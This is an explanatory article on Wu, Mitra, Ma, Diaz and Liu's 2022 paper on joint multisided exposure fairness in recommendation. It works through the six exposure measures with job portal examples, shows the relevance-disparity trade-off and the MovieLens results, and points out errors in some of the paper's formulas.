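# Joint multisided exposure fairness in recommendation (Wu, Mitra, Ma, Diaz and Liu, 2022)

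## What is exposure fairness, and what did the 2022 paper start from?

Exposure fairness is a standard for judging search engines and recommender systems by how they divide users' attention among the items they could show. A recommender system is software that picks films, songs, jobs or other items for a particular person, usually as a ranked list. Exposure is the probability that a user sees an item, which researchers estimate from the item's position in the list. The basic idea is that items of similar relevance should get similar exposure. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which items to compare and which users to measure their exposure to.

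*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends this standard to both sides of a recommender system, covering the people who receive recommendations as well as the items, and therefore the people who make or sell those items. Haolun Wu of McGill University and Bhaskar Mitra of Microsoft contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Chen Ma, Fernando Diaz and Xue Liu. It appeared in July 2022 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, in Madrid. Its mathematics builds on a framework from *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), which Diaz led and wrote with Mitra, Michael Ekstrand, Asia Biega and Ben Carterette.

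### How a ranked list allocates attention

People look at the top of a list far more than the bottom. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) describe a hypothetical case in which six people apply for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts the three men above the three women.

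Now suppose attention falls off as 1/log₂(1 + rank), a common assumption in search evaluation. The men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance has turned into about 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims print 30%, which does not follow from their own formula. They may have had in mind the absolute gap between the two averages, which is 0.32.)

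Wu and colleagues, following the researcher Kate Crawford, call lost chances of this kind allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds economic opportunity from some people and gives it to others. They also describe representational harm, in which the results reinforce a stereotype, whether or not anyone loses money. Their example comes from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising, which found that ads suggesting a search for arrest records appeared disproportionately for first names that identify a person as Black.

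Sorting by score is a deliberate choice based on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977 and which has guided the design of search systems ever since. The principle is to list items in decreasing order of their probability of relevance. If a list's value to the user is the sum, over all items, of attention times relevance, then that sum is largest when the most relevant item gets the most attention, the next most relevant gets the next most, and so on. This holds whenever attention decreases down the list. But the sum counts only the user's benefit. An item that is only slightly more relevant than another is ranked above it, however much more attention the higher position gets. If two items are equally relevant, a system can put the same one first every time without reducing the sum.

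### The expected-exposure framework

Diaz and colleagues wanted a score that would register the difference between breaking a tie the same way forever and sharing the top place. They needed a browsing model first, meaning a simple model of how far down a list a user looks. The one that matters here comes from rank-biased precision (RBP), a measure of search quality by Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel. In effect, the user always looks at the first item and after each item goes on to the next with probability γ, the patience factor. The exposure of an item at rank r is therefore

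exposure = γ^(r−1).

The choice of γ makes a large difference. The tenth item has an exposure of about 0.002 when γ is 0.5, the value in the 2020 experiments, and about 0.13 when γ is 0.8, the value in the 2022 paper. Other browsing models can replace RBP, and Diaz and colleagues also work through one in which a user is more likely to stop after finding something relevant.

A fixed list cannot give two equally relevant items equal exposure, because one must rank above the other. The framework therefore lets a system draw a new ranking each time from a stochastic ranking policy, which is a probability distribution over all possible orderings of the items. An item's expected exposure is its average exposure across all rankings, weighted by each ranking's probability. A fixed list is the special case in which one ranking has probability 1.

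Under Diaz and colleagues' principle of equal expected exposure, items that are equally relevant to a given information need should receive the same exposure in expectation. They offer it as a complement to the older rule that more relevant items come first. The ideal system still ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones and shuffles only within each level of relevance.

This gives a way to compute what each item ought to get. Imagine an oracle that knows which m of the n items are relevant. There are m!(n−m)! best possible rankings, all with the relevant items on top, and the oracle picks one of them uniformly at random. Each relevant item then lands on each of the top m ranks equally often, so its target exposure is the average of the top m exposures:

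target for a relevant item = (1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)) / m = (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ)).

For irrelevant items the 2020 paper says only that the target is "close to zero", since there are usually so many of them. The exact value follows from the formula that the same paper gives for several grades of relevance. The irrelevant items share ranks m+1 to n, so

target for an irrelevant item = (γ^m − γ^n) / ((n − m)(1 − γ)).

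The score is the squared difference between an item's expected exposure and its target, summed over all items. Lower is better, and zero means the system matches the oracle.

With γ = 0.5, the exposures at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If there are three items, of which A and B are equally relevant and C is irrelevant, then A and B should each get the average of the top two exposures, 0.75, and C should get 0.25.

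| Policy | A | B | C | Summed squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Always A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| A before B 80% of the time, C last | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Coin flip between A and B, C last | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shuffle all three | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.167 |

The coin flip is no worse for the user than the fixed list, because both give the two relevant items a total exposure of 1.5 and both satisfy the probability ranking principle. The full shuffle treats all three items alike but scores worse than the fixed list, because it gives C exposure that should go to A and B. Randomness helps only among items of equal relevance, which is why the disparity and relevance parts of the score trade off against each other.

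If C's target in the example were exactly zero, rather than "close to zero", the coin flip would score 0.0625, and even the oracle could not reach a perfect score. The approximation is harmless in a large catalogue. With 3,706 films, ten of them relevant, and γ = 0.8, the exact target for an irrelevant film is about 0.00015. *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same five people, writes out the irrelevant items' share. Its exponents start at 1 instead of 0, so every target is γ times the 2020 value (0.375, 0.375 and 0.125 in the example). This is harmless as long as the exponents for the system's own exposures also start at 1.

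This only partly settles the case of the six job applicants, because equal expected exposure applies to items of the same relevance and the applicants have six different scores. If each score counts as its own grade, the target reproduces the sorted list, with the men first. If all six scores count as one grade, each applicant has a target of 0.55 under the same drop-off in attention. What counts as fair therefore depends on where one grade ends and the next begins. With yes-or-no relevance labels, everyone who gets a yes has the same grade.

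Diaz and colleagues compare an item's exposure with its target separately for each information need. An older standard, the equity of attention of Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, adds up an item's exposure across all queries before comparing it with relevance, so a system can compensate an item by showing it to people who were looking for something else. Comparing each need separately prevents this. But Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey of the field that Diaz co-wrote, that it also makes the measure hard to apply to recommendation, where every user's need is more or less unique. Shuffling the results evens out exposure quickly when thousands of people type the same query, but one person on a film site may only ever look at a few lists.

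The 2022 paper adapts the framework by replacing each query with a user. It arranges the expected exposures in a table with one row per user and one column per item. The real system's table is called the system exposure, E, and the ideal policy's table is called the target exposure, E*.

### Groups of users, and what they get to see

The 2020 framework grouped items but not users. One can add up the exposure of all documents whose authors belong to a demographic group and compare the total with a target for that group, such as an equal share or a share proportional to the group's relevance. But if a job site showed each woman slightly too few well-paid openings, the calculation would not add those shortfalls together.

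Burke had already argued for considering both consumers and providers in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), which sorted recommender systems by who has a claim to fair treatment. A bank that recommends its own credit cards has to be fair to consumers, since it is the only provider. A site like Kiva, where donors fund small loans around the world, has to be fair to the borrowers' side, since the donors get no direct benefit. A rental site has to be fair to both sides. Minority applicants should be shown properties similar to those shown to white applicants, and minority landlords should be referred highly qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

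Ekstrand and colleagues gave an example in which fairness to the two sides cannot be assessed separately. Suppose a rental site steers tenants with poor credit histories towards minority landlords and sends better prospective tenants to other landlords. All the landlords may get plenty of exposure, but the site discriminates in which tenants it shows their listings to. Neither Burke nor the survey developed a formal measure of exposure that captures this.

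Much formal work on two-sided fairness existed by then, but most of it defined fairness to users differently, as serving every group equally well. The usual measure is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It divides each item's relevance by log₂(1 + rank), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used a method that penalised differences in NDCG between groups of users, by gender or by age, and used exposure only for fairness to items.

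Two groups can have equal NDCG and still be treated very unequally. For example, a site might have eight job openings that suit every applicant equally, four well paid and four badly paid, and show the well-paid jobs to men and the badly paid ones to women. Every list contains only relevant jobs, so NDCG over the four places is 1 for both groups, and a test of service quality would detect no problem.

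The example is artificial, but Burke noted that a system can produce such a split even with no demographic data, for instance if men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs and the system learns from clicks. If the same clicks then serve as the relevance labels for NDCG, the split will be scored as good service. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Facebook by Muhammad Ali and others, which found that ads reached racial and gender groups unevenly even when the advertiser wanted an even spread.

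Quality of service and exposure also call for different remedies. A place in a list is what economists call a rivalrous good, because only one item can hold it at a time. Some items therefore have to lose exposure if others are to gain it. Good service is mostly not rivalrous, since one user's excellent recommendations are not usually the reason for another user's poor ones. Ekstrand and colleagues warn against closing a gap in service by making the better-served group's results worse.

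The 2022 paper aims to fill this gap. Its review of two-sided work names only one exception to the focus on service quality, a 2018 paper by Burke, Nasim Sonboli and Aldo Ordonez-Gauger. The gap is a little narrower than that suggests, because Toshihiro Kamishima and Shotaro Akaho had already proposed in 2017 that the probability of recommending an item should not depend on the user's protected class, which is a condition on who sees what. But that condition, at least as Ekstrand and colleagues describe it, leaves out relevance and position in the list, while the six measures in the 2022 paper include both. The six measures start from the difference between E and E* for every user and item, and vary only in how they group users and items before squaring it.

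## How are the six measures defined, and how do they differ?

Wu and colleagues explain the six measures with a job portal that recommends openings (the items) to job seekers (the users). The first letter of each measure's name shows whether it treats users individually (I), in groups (G) or all together (A). The second letter shows whether it treats items individually (I) or in groups (G). The F stands for fairness, but a lower score is better.

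- II-F: each job seeker should get fair exposure to every job they qualify for.
- IG-F: if the jobs fall into a high-paid and a low-paid group, no job seeker should see too much of either.
- GI-F: the women who qualify for a particular job should, as a group, get fair exposure to it, and so should the men.
- GG-F: the portal should not steer women as a group towards low-paid jobs.
- AI-F: no single job should get too much or too little exposure across all job seekers together.
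- AG-F: no group of jobs should either, for example the jobs at businesses whose owners belong to a historically marginalised group.

GG-F can detect segregation as well as differences in pay. In a second example, Wu and colleagues group both job seekers and employers by race. If the jobs suited everyone equally, a portal that recommended mostly Black-owned businesses to Black job seekers and mostly white employers to white job seekers would score badly, even if all the jobs paid the same. They link this segregation to what the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls the "New Jim Code".

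Since the target exposure depends on relevance, a portal can show surgical posts mainly to surgeons without any penalty.

### One formula for all six

For user i and item j, the deviation E_ij − E*_ij is positive when the system gives the item too much exposure and negative when it gives too little. GG-F starts by averaging the deviations for each pair of a user group U and an item group D:

M(U, D) = Σ_(i in U) Σ_(j in D) p(i|U) p(j|D) (E_ij − E*_ij).

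The weights p(i|U) add up to 1 over the users in the group, and the weights p(j|D) add up to 1 over the items. The simplest choice is to weight all users and all items equally, which makes M(U, D) an ordinary average. Wu and colleagues also allow weights proportional to how much each user uses the system or how popular each item is.

The second step is to square each of these averages and take the mean over all pairs of groups:

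GG-F = 1/(|G_u| · |G_d|) × Σ_U Σ_D M(U, D)²,

where |G_u| is the number of user groups and |G_d| the number of item groups.

M(U, D) can also be read as a difference between two probabilities. For a user drawn at random from U and an item drawn at random from D, using the weights, it is the chance that the user sees the item under the real system minus the chance under the ideal one.

The other five measures use the same formula with different groups. At one extreme every user is a group of one, and at the other all users form a single group.

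| Measure | User groups | Item groups | Quantity inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-F | one per user | one per item | a single deviation |
| IG-F | one per user | e.g. high-paid, low-paid | one user's average over an item group |
| GI-F | e.g. women, men | one per item | a user group's average for one item |
| GG-F | e.g. women, men | e.g. high-paid, low-paid | a user group's average over an item group |
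| AI-F | everyone together | one per item | all users' average for one item |
| AG-F | everyone together | e.g. high-paid, low-paid | all users' average over an item group |

Two of the six measures were not new. II-F is the score that Diaz and colleagues proposed in 2020, except that it averages the squared deviations instead of adding them up. The fixed list of three items that scored 0.125 as a sum therefore scores about 0.042 as an average. IG-F comes from the 2020 paper's measure for groups of documents.

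The paper gives two formulas for AI-F that do not quite agree. The first, in terms of probabilities, averages over the items. The second, in terms of the exposure table, omits the division by the number of items. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, restore it. The error does not change which of two systems scores better on the same catalogue. But on a catalogue of 3,706 films it makes AI-F 3,706 times larger, so AI-F is no longer on the same scale as II-F.

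### Why averaging before squaring matters

*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) distinguishes II-F from AI-F by the order of operations. II-F compares the real and ideal exposures for each user and then combines the results, while AI-F combines the exposures across users and then makes the comparison. The order matters only because the differences are squared. Without squaring, the average of the differences would equal the difference of the averages. Positive and negative deviations can cancel when they are combined before squaring, but a squared deviation can only add to the score.

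The deviations can cancel completely. Suppose a portal shows each user one job, and it has two users, a surgeon and a welder, and one suitable job for each. It always shows the surgeon the welding job and the welder the surgical job. Every deviation is 1 or −1, so II-F is 1, the worst possible score. But each job gets as much exposure overall as it should, so AI-F is 0.

AI-F lets an item's overexposure to some users offset its underexposure to others, which Diaz and colleagues' framework does not allow. This is reasonable for measuring whether the whole system neglects an item, but a good AI-F score is not evidence that the item is reaching the users it is relevant to.

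With equal weights for all users, AI-F can never exceed II-F (so long as AI-F keeps its division by the number of items). The gap between them has an exact meaning, because the mean of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

II-F = AI-F + the variance of the deviation across users, averaged over items.

Rampisela and colleagues note that AI-F should look better than II-F when a system recommends many different items instead of showing the same few to everyone. In the equation, the variance is zero if every user has the same deviations, so the two scores are equal. If the system errs in different directions for different users, II-F includes those errors in full, while AI-F includes only what is left after they cancel.

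### Six portals with the same II-F

If II-F is zero, every deviation is zero, and so are the other five scores. The other five are needed because two systems with the same II-F above zero can be wrong in very different ways. Diaz and colleagues similarly noted in 2020 that the same total could come from errors spread evenly over equally relevant documents or from large errors on a few of them. The 2022 paper applies the point to groups of people and items.

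The paper's example has four candidates and four jobs. Candidates a1 and a2 belong to one group, such as women, and b1 and b2 to another, such as men. Jobs x1 and x2 are high-paid, and y1 and y2 are low-paid. All four jobs are relevant to all four candidates. The portal displays one job at a time and the candidate always looks at it, so a job's exposure is the probability that the portal displays it. The target exposure is therefore 0.25 for every pair of candidate and job.

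Wu and colleagues compare six fictitious job portals. The table shows reconstructions that fit the paper's account of which portal is unfair on which measure. In each one, every candidate sees two of the four jobs with probability 0.5 each and never sees the other two.

| Portal | Who sees what | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | a1 and b1 see x1, y1; a2 and b2 see x2, y2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
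| (b) | a1 and b1 see x1, x2; a2 and b2 see y1, y2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) | a1 and a2 see x1, y1; b1 and b2 see x2, y2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) | everyone sees x1, y1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| (e) | a1 and a2 see x1, x2; b1 and b2 see y1, y2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| (f) | everyone sees x1, x2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

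Every deviation in the table is either 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 or 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Both square to 0.0625, so II-F is the same throughout.

In portal (e), both members of group a see both high-paid jobs too often. All four deviations are 0.25, so their average is also 0.25. The average for group a and the low-paid jobs is −0.25, and group b has the same two averages with the signs reversed. The square of each average is 0.0625, so GG-F, the mean of the four squares, is also 0.0625. In portal (b), a1's deviations for the two high-paid jobs are both 0.25 and a2's are both −0.25, so the four average to zero. The averages for the other three pairs of groups are also zero, so GG-F is zero.

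Portal (b) does not discriminate between women and men, but it sends one woman (a1) only to well-paid jobs and the other (a2) only to badly paid ones. In GG-F, a1's surplus offsets a2's shortfall. IG-F captures the problem because it measures exposure for each candidate separately.

Portals (e) and (f) have the same GG-F, though most people would probably judge them very differently. In (e), one group sees the good jobs and the other sees the bad ones. In (f), everyone sees only the good jobs, and employers with low-paid openings lose out. GG-F shows that some group's exposure to some kind of job is off target, but not whether other groups' exposure is off target in the same way.

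AG-F separates the two cases. When the user groups are the same size, and all users and items have equal weight, the variance rule applies again:

GG-F = AG-F + the variance of M(U, D) between user groups, averaged over item groups.

The difference between the groups accounts for the whole score in portal (e) and none of it in portal (f). Telling whether a portal treats women and men differently therefore requires GG-F minus AG-F, not just GG-F.

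None of the six scores shows the direction of an error. If portal (e) gave the good jobs to group b instead, every number in its row would stay the same. To find out which group is losing, one has to check the signs of the averages M(U, D).

### When a zero on one measure guarantees a zero on another

Wu and colleagues list several implications between zero scores and leave most of the proofs to the reader. They are:

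- II-F = 0 implies that all the others are 0.
- IG-F = 0 implies GG-F = 0, and so does GI-F = 0.
- GI-F = 0 implies AI-F = 0.
- GG-F = 0 implies AG-F = 0, and so does AI-F = 0.

The proofs all use the fact that an average of zeros is zero. If IG-F is zero, then each user's average deviation over each item group is zero. Averaging those numbers over the users in a group gives M(U, D), which must also be zero. If GI-F is zero, then each user group's average deviation for each item is zero. Averaging over the items in a group again gives M(U, D), because the order of averaging over users and items makes no difference. The step from AI-F to AG-F is the same argument with everyone in a single user group.

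The converses fail because of cancellation, and the six portals include a counterexample to each. Portal (a) scores zero on every measure except II-F, even though it never shows a1 half of the jobs that suit her. In (b), GG-F is zero but IG-F is not. In (c), GG-F and AI-F are both zero but GI-F is not. In (d), AG-F and GG-F are zero but AI-F is not, while in (e), AG-F and AI-F are zero but GG-F is not. Portals (d) and (e) therefore also show that a zero on GG-F does not imply a zero on AI-F, or the reverse.

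Two of the implications, from GI-F to AI-F and from GG-F to AG-F, need a condition that the paper does not state. Both go from fairness for each user group to fairness for all users together, so the average over all users must be a weighted average of the group averages. This holds if each user belongs to exactly one group and all users have equal weight. It can fail if some users belong to no group.

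Suppose the portal gives a1, a2, b1 and b2 exactly the target exposure, but a fifth candidate has not stated a gender and always sees x1. GI-F and GG-F are zero because they cover only candidates in the two gender groups. The fifth candidate's deviations are 0.75 for x1 and −0.25 for each of the other jobs. Averaged over all five candidates, the deviations are 0.15 and −0.05, so AI-F is 0.0075 and AG-F is 0.0025. These values are small because only one candidate in five is affected.

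The condition can also fail if the weights are inconsistent. In portal (b), for example, a1 and b1 might use the portal nine times as often as a2 and b2. With equal weights, GI-F is zero. With weights proportional to use, the average deviation for a high-paid job is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.2, and AI-F is 0.04. An evaluator who used equal weights for GI-F and usage weights for AI-F would conclude that the portal is perfectly fair to each group but unfair overall.

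The choice of weights affects the results even when the same weights are used throughout. Replacing equal weights with usage weights would raise GI-F, GG-F, AI-F and AG-F for portal (b) from 0 to 0.04, because usage weights count visits rather than people, and most visits to this portal come from the people who see the good jobs.

### Groups of different sizes

Real systems rarely score exactly zero, so it is more useful to know when a low score on one measure means a low score on another. If all groups on a side are the same size and the weights are equal, this holds whenever a zero on the first measure implies a zero on the second. The second measure is then at most as large as the first, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Under these conditions II-F is the largest of the six measures, as it is in every row of the table.

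This ordering can fail when the groups differ in size, because the formula gives every group the same weight. Suppose the portal has ten equally relevant jobs, one high-paid and nine low-paid, and always shows the high-paid one. Each job's target is 0.1, so the deviations are 0.9 for the high-paid job and −0.1 for each of the others. II-F is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09. IG-F is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, more than four times as large.

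With equal weights, IG-F is at most k times II-F, where k is the number of items divided by the product of the number of item groups and the size of the smallest group. Here k is 10/(2 × 1) = 5. A portal reaches this limit if the only high-paid job has a deviation of 1 and the other nine jobs have deviations of 0, which makes II-F 0.1 and IG-F 0.5. This can arise under the convention that Rampisela and colleagues use, in which a user with no relevant items has a target of zero for every item.

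Wu and colleagues call their formula for IG-F identical to the group measure in the 2020 paper by Diaz and colleagues, but the earlier measure adds up the exposure in each group, whereas IG-F with equal weights averages it. If the groups are the same size, this changes only the scale of the score. If they differ in size, it also changes how much each group contributes. In the example with ten jobs, the total deviation is 0.9 for the high-paid group and −0.9 for the low-paid group, so both contribute equally to a measure based on totals. With averages, the high-paid group contributes 81 times as much.

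Giving each user group equal weight is attractive because a measure that weighted every user equally could overlook harm to a minority. For example, suppose two job portals each serve nine men and one woman, and show each user one of two equally relevant jobs at a time. In the first portal, the men see each job half the time, but the woman always sees the same one. In the second, the woman sees each job half the time, but all nine men always see the same one.

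| Who always sees the same job | II-F | GI-F | AI-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| The nine men | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.2025 |

GI-F is the same in both portals, but II-F is nine times as high in the second and AI-F is 81 times as high. AI-F is also larger than GI-F in the second portal, which could not happen if the groups were the same size. A drawback of protecting small groups in this way is that one person's recommendations can account for all of a GI-F score, as the woman's do in the first portal.

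## What do the measures show about trade-offs?

A recommender can get a bad II-F score by concentrating exposure on too few items or by giving it to the wrong ones. Diaz and colleagues separated these two faults by expanding the square. For one user, with a sum over all items j,

Σ (E_j − E*_j)² = Σ E_j² − 2 Σ E_j E*_j + Σ E*_j².

The first term, disparity, is large when a few items get most of the exposure, whichever items they are. The second term, relevance, is large when the exposure goes to items with high target exposure. It is subtracted, so more relevance lowers the score. The third term depends only on the target exposure, so it is the same for every system.

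All fixed lists have the same disparity, because each assigns the exposures 1, γ, γ² and so on to its items in some order. A perfectly ranked fixed list therefore has the same disparity as one with every relevant item at the bottom. A full shuffle has the lowest disparity possible.

### Measuring disparity from a random shuffle

Wu and colleagues changed the split slightly. They subtract the random exposure E~, which is what each item would get from a full shuffle, from both the system exposure and the target. With Eδ = E − E~ and EΔ = E* − E~, the deviation E − E* equals Eδ − EΔ, and the same expansion gives

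Σ (E_j − E*_j)² = Σ Eδ_j² − 2 Σ Eδ_j EΔ_j + Σ EΔ_j².

II-F is the average of this over users and items. The disparity term now measures how far the system's exposure is from that of a random shuffle, and the relevance term measures how far it departs from the shuffle in the same direction as the target. The relevance term can be negative if the system shifts exposure away from relevant items.

The table applies both versions to the earlier three-item example, where A and B are relevant, C is not, and γ is 0.5. The constant is 1.1875 in the first version and 0.167 in the second.

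| Policy | Disparity, 2020 | Relevance, 2020 | Disparity, 2022 | Relevance, 2022 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, B, C | 1.3125 | 2.375 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Coin flip between A and B, C last | 1.1875 | 2.375 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Shuffle all three | 1.021 | 2.042 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Both versions of the disparity put systems in the same order. Wu and colleagues omit the proof for lack of space, but it is short. Under RBP, every ranking of n items hands out the same total exposure, S = 1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1), and a shuffle gives each item S/n. Therefore

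Σ (E_j − S/n)² = Σ E_j² − S²/n,

and the new disparity is the old one minus a constant (1.021 in the example). The proof fails for browsing models in which users stop after finding something relevant, because the total exposure then depends on the order of the items.

For groups, subtracting the random exposure does affect the order. Suppose the portal with one high-paid job and nine low-paid ones shows one job at a time, and h is the probability that it shows the high-paid job. The average exposures of the two groups are then h and (1 − h)/9. Without the subtraction, disparity is lowest when h is 1/82, or about 1.2%, whereas a shuffle would show the high-paid job 10% of the time. The portal could therefore reduce its disparity by hiding the high-paid job. With each group's total exposure instead of its average, disparity would be lowest at 50%. Subtracting the random exposure first moves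 the minimum to 10% in both cases.

Exposure counts as neutral when each group of items receives the same share of exposure as its share of the catalogue. If a tenth of the jobs on a portal are well paid and they receive a tenth of the exposure, there is no disparity between them and the other jobs.

### An error in the group formulas

For a pair of groups, let Mδ and MΔ be the weighted averages of Eδ and EΔ. The quantity inside the square is then Mδ − MΔ, and

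(Mδ − MΔ)² = Mδ² − 2 Mδ MΔ + MΔ².

The relevance component should therefore be 2(Σ p·Eδ)(Σ p·EΔ), averaged over all pairs of groups, where p are the weights. For the five measures other than II-F, the paper's table of components instead lists (Σ 2p·Eδ·EΔ)², which multiplies Eδ by EΔ for each user and item before averaging, then squares the result.

The printed formula cannot be right, because it does not reduce to the formula for II-F when every group has one member. It also loses the sign of the relevance. In the earlier example, a portal shows a surgeon and a welder one job each. If each job is its own group, the relevance should be 0.5 for a portal that always shows the right job and −0.5 for one that always shows the wrong job, but the printed formula gives 0.25 for both.

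The overall scores and the disparity components do not depend on this formula, but the group-level relevance results below depend on which form the experiments used.

### What happens when the lists become more random

To study the trade-off, Wu and colleagues took trained recommenders that had already produced ranked lists for MovieLens1M, a dataset with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. They grouped users by gender or age and films by genre. They then added randomness with the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one item at a time without replacement. The chance of drawing an item next is proportional to

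exp(Y/β),

where Y is the recommender's relevance score for the item and β sets the amount of randomness. If two films have scores of 2 and 1, the odds of drawing the first before the second are about 2,981 to 1 when β is 1/8, and about 1.13 to 1 when β is 8. These were the two ends of the range in the study. The odds between two films stay the same whatever other films are still available.

The researchers set γ to 0.8 and, for each user, sampled 100 rankings of the recommender's top 100 films. Even the most random setting was therefore far from a shuffle of the whole catalogue. Shuffling 100 films gives each an exposure of 0.05, compared with about 0.0013 for shuffling all 3,706. A film outside a user's top 100 gained no exposure to that user from a higher β.

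As β rose, both disparity and relevance fell on all six measures. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stochastic policy cannot have low disparity and high relevance at once. That is too strong in general, because an oracle can remove some disparity without losing relevance by shuffling only the relevant items, as the coin flip does in the table above. With γ at 0.8, such shuffling would cut the disparity of a fixed list by about 27% for a user with ten relevant films and by about 82% for a user with fifty. Real recommenders lose relevance sooner because they do not know exactly which films are relevant, so their shuffling also promotes irrelevant ones.

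The trade-off also depends on how the rankings are shuffled. In earlier work, Diaz and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce sampling with random swaps that ignored the relevance scores, using search results from a 2004 evaluation campaign and a larger MovieLens dataset. Plackett-Luce sampling gave more relevance at every level of disparity.

The overall scores also tended to fall as β rose, so the more random lists were generally fairer by these measures. The full shuffle had the worst score in the three-item example because the fixed list there was already excellent. For a user whose ten relevant films are all among the 100, a fixed list gets a better II-F than a shuffle only if about 67% or more of its exposure goes to relevant films. A mediocre recommender can therefore improve its II-F by shuffling, even though its users see fewer films they want. Anyone using II-F to choose a level of randomness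 should also look at the relevance component.

### Which recommender has the best trade-off?

Plotting relevance against disparity for every level of randomness gives a curve for each recommender. The area under it is a summary that Diaz and colleagues introduced, and a larger area means more relevance for the same disparity. Wu and colleagues scaled both components to run from 0 to 1 and compared five standard recommendation methods:

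| Measure | BPRMF | LDA | PureSVD | SLIM | WRMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 0.6331 | 0.5664 | 0.5830 | **0.6408** | 0.5996 |
| IG | **0.4774** | 0.4088 | 0.4102 | 0.4654 | 0.4769 |
| GI | 0.2904 | 0.2837 | 0.2921 | 0.2776 | **0.3135** |
| GG | 0.2953 | 0.3164 | 0.3030 | 0.2851 | **0.3186** |
| AI | 0.2712 | 0.2687 | 0.2755 | 0.2605 | **0.2957** |
| AG | 0.2814 | 0.3115 | 0.2942 | 0.2752 | **0.3139** |

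SLIM is best on II and worst on GI, GG, AI and AG. LDA is worst on II but second-best on GG and AG. A company that chose its recommender by II alone would therefore pick the model with the worst trade-off on four of the other measures. Some of the leads are tiny, such as BPRMF's 0.0005 over WRMF on IG, and the table has no error margins.

The faulty relevance formula may partly explain the reversal. A system that shows a fixed list a fraction t of the time and a full shuffle otherwise has disparity proportional to t² and, by the correct algebra, relevance proportional to t. After scaling, relevance is the square root of disparity, and the area under the curve is 2/3 on every measure. With the printed formula, relevance on the five group-level measures is also proportional to t², so their areas drop to 1/2.

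In the published table, every II area is above 0.56 and every other area is below 0.48. One might expect this if the experiments used the printed formula, but it is only a hint that they did, because Plackett-Luce sampling is not a simple mixture of a list and a shuffle, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether they scaled each recommender's values separately or all five together.

### How often the measures agree

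The comparison of overall scores does not have this problem. Wu and colleagues took 15 recommenders at seven levels of randomness each and ranked the resulting 105 systems on each of the six measures. They calculated the Kendall rank correlation between each pair of measures. This is the share of system pairs that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

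II-F generally had a low correlation with the other five measures. The measures therefore disagree about working recommenders, which the six portals had shown only to be possible in principle. The low correlation is more striking because adding randomness tends to lower all six scores, which by itself should make them agree.

GG-F correlated strongly with AG-F, especially when users were grouped as women and men rather than into the more numerous age groups. Wu and colleagues expected this because AG-F is GG-F with a single user group, and having two large groups is similar to having one.

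The result is a problem for anyone who wants to use GG-F to detect stereotyping, because AG-F does not account for gender. If the two measures rank systems in nearly the same order, then either GG-F mostly measures whether genres get too much or too little exposure among all users, or the gap between women and men happens to rise and fall with that overall imbalance. In both cases, ranking recommenders by GG-F gives little information about gender beyond what a ranking by AG-F would give. GG-F minus AG-F would be more informative, but the study does not report it.

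### Training a recommender on two measures at once

Adding randomness to a finished recommender is a crude way to make it fairer. The alternative is to train the recommender on the measures themselves, which Wu and colleagues did using matrix factorization. This common method represents each user and film by a list of numbers (64 here) and multiplies the two lists together to get a relevance score.

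Training makes small changes to these numbers to reduce the error, so the error has to change smoothly with the scores. It doesn't when the ranking is drawn at random, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the ranking unchanged and occasionally swaps two films. Wu and colleagues adopted a solution from Diaz and colleagues, which has two parts.

The first part makes the random draw by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each film's score and sorting the films by the result. This produces exactly the same distribution of rankings as Plackett-Luce sampling. Since the random numbers do not depend on the scores, one can hold them fixed and calculate the effect of changing a score.

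The second part deals with the sorting. After converting the noisy scores into probabilities p̃ that add up to 1, one calculates a smooth rank for film j:

smooth rank of j = Σ_(k ≠ j) 1 / (1 + exp((p̃_j − p̃_k)/τ)).

Each term is close to 1 if film k is well ahead of j and close to 0 if it is well behind, so the sum approximately counts the films ahead of j. The parameter τ, set to 0.1, controls the smoothing. The exposures follow from the ranks, and averaging them over 100 draws of the noise gives the expected exposure.

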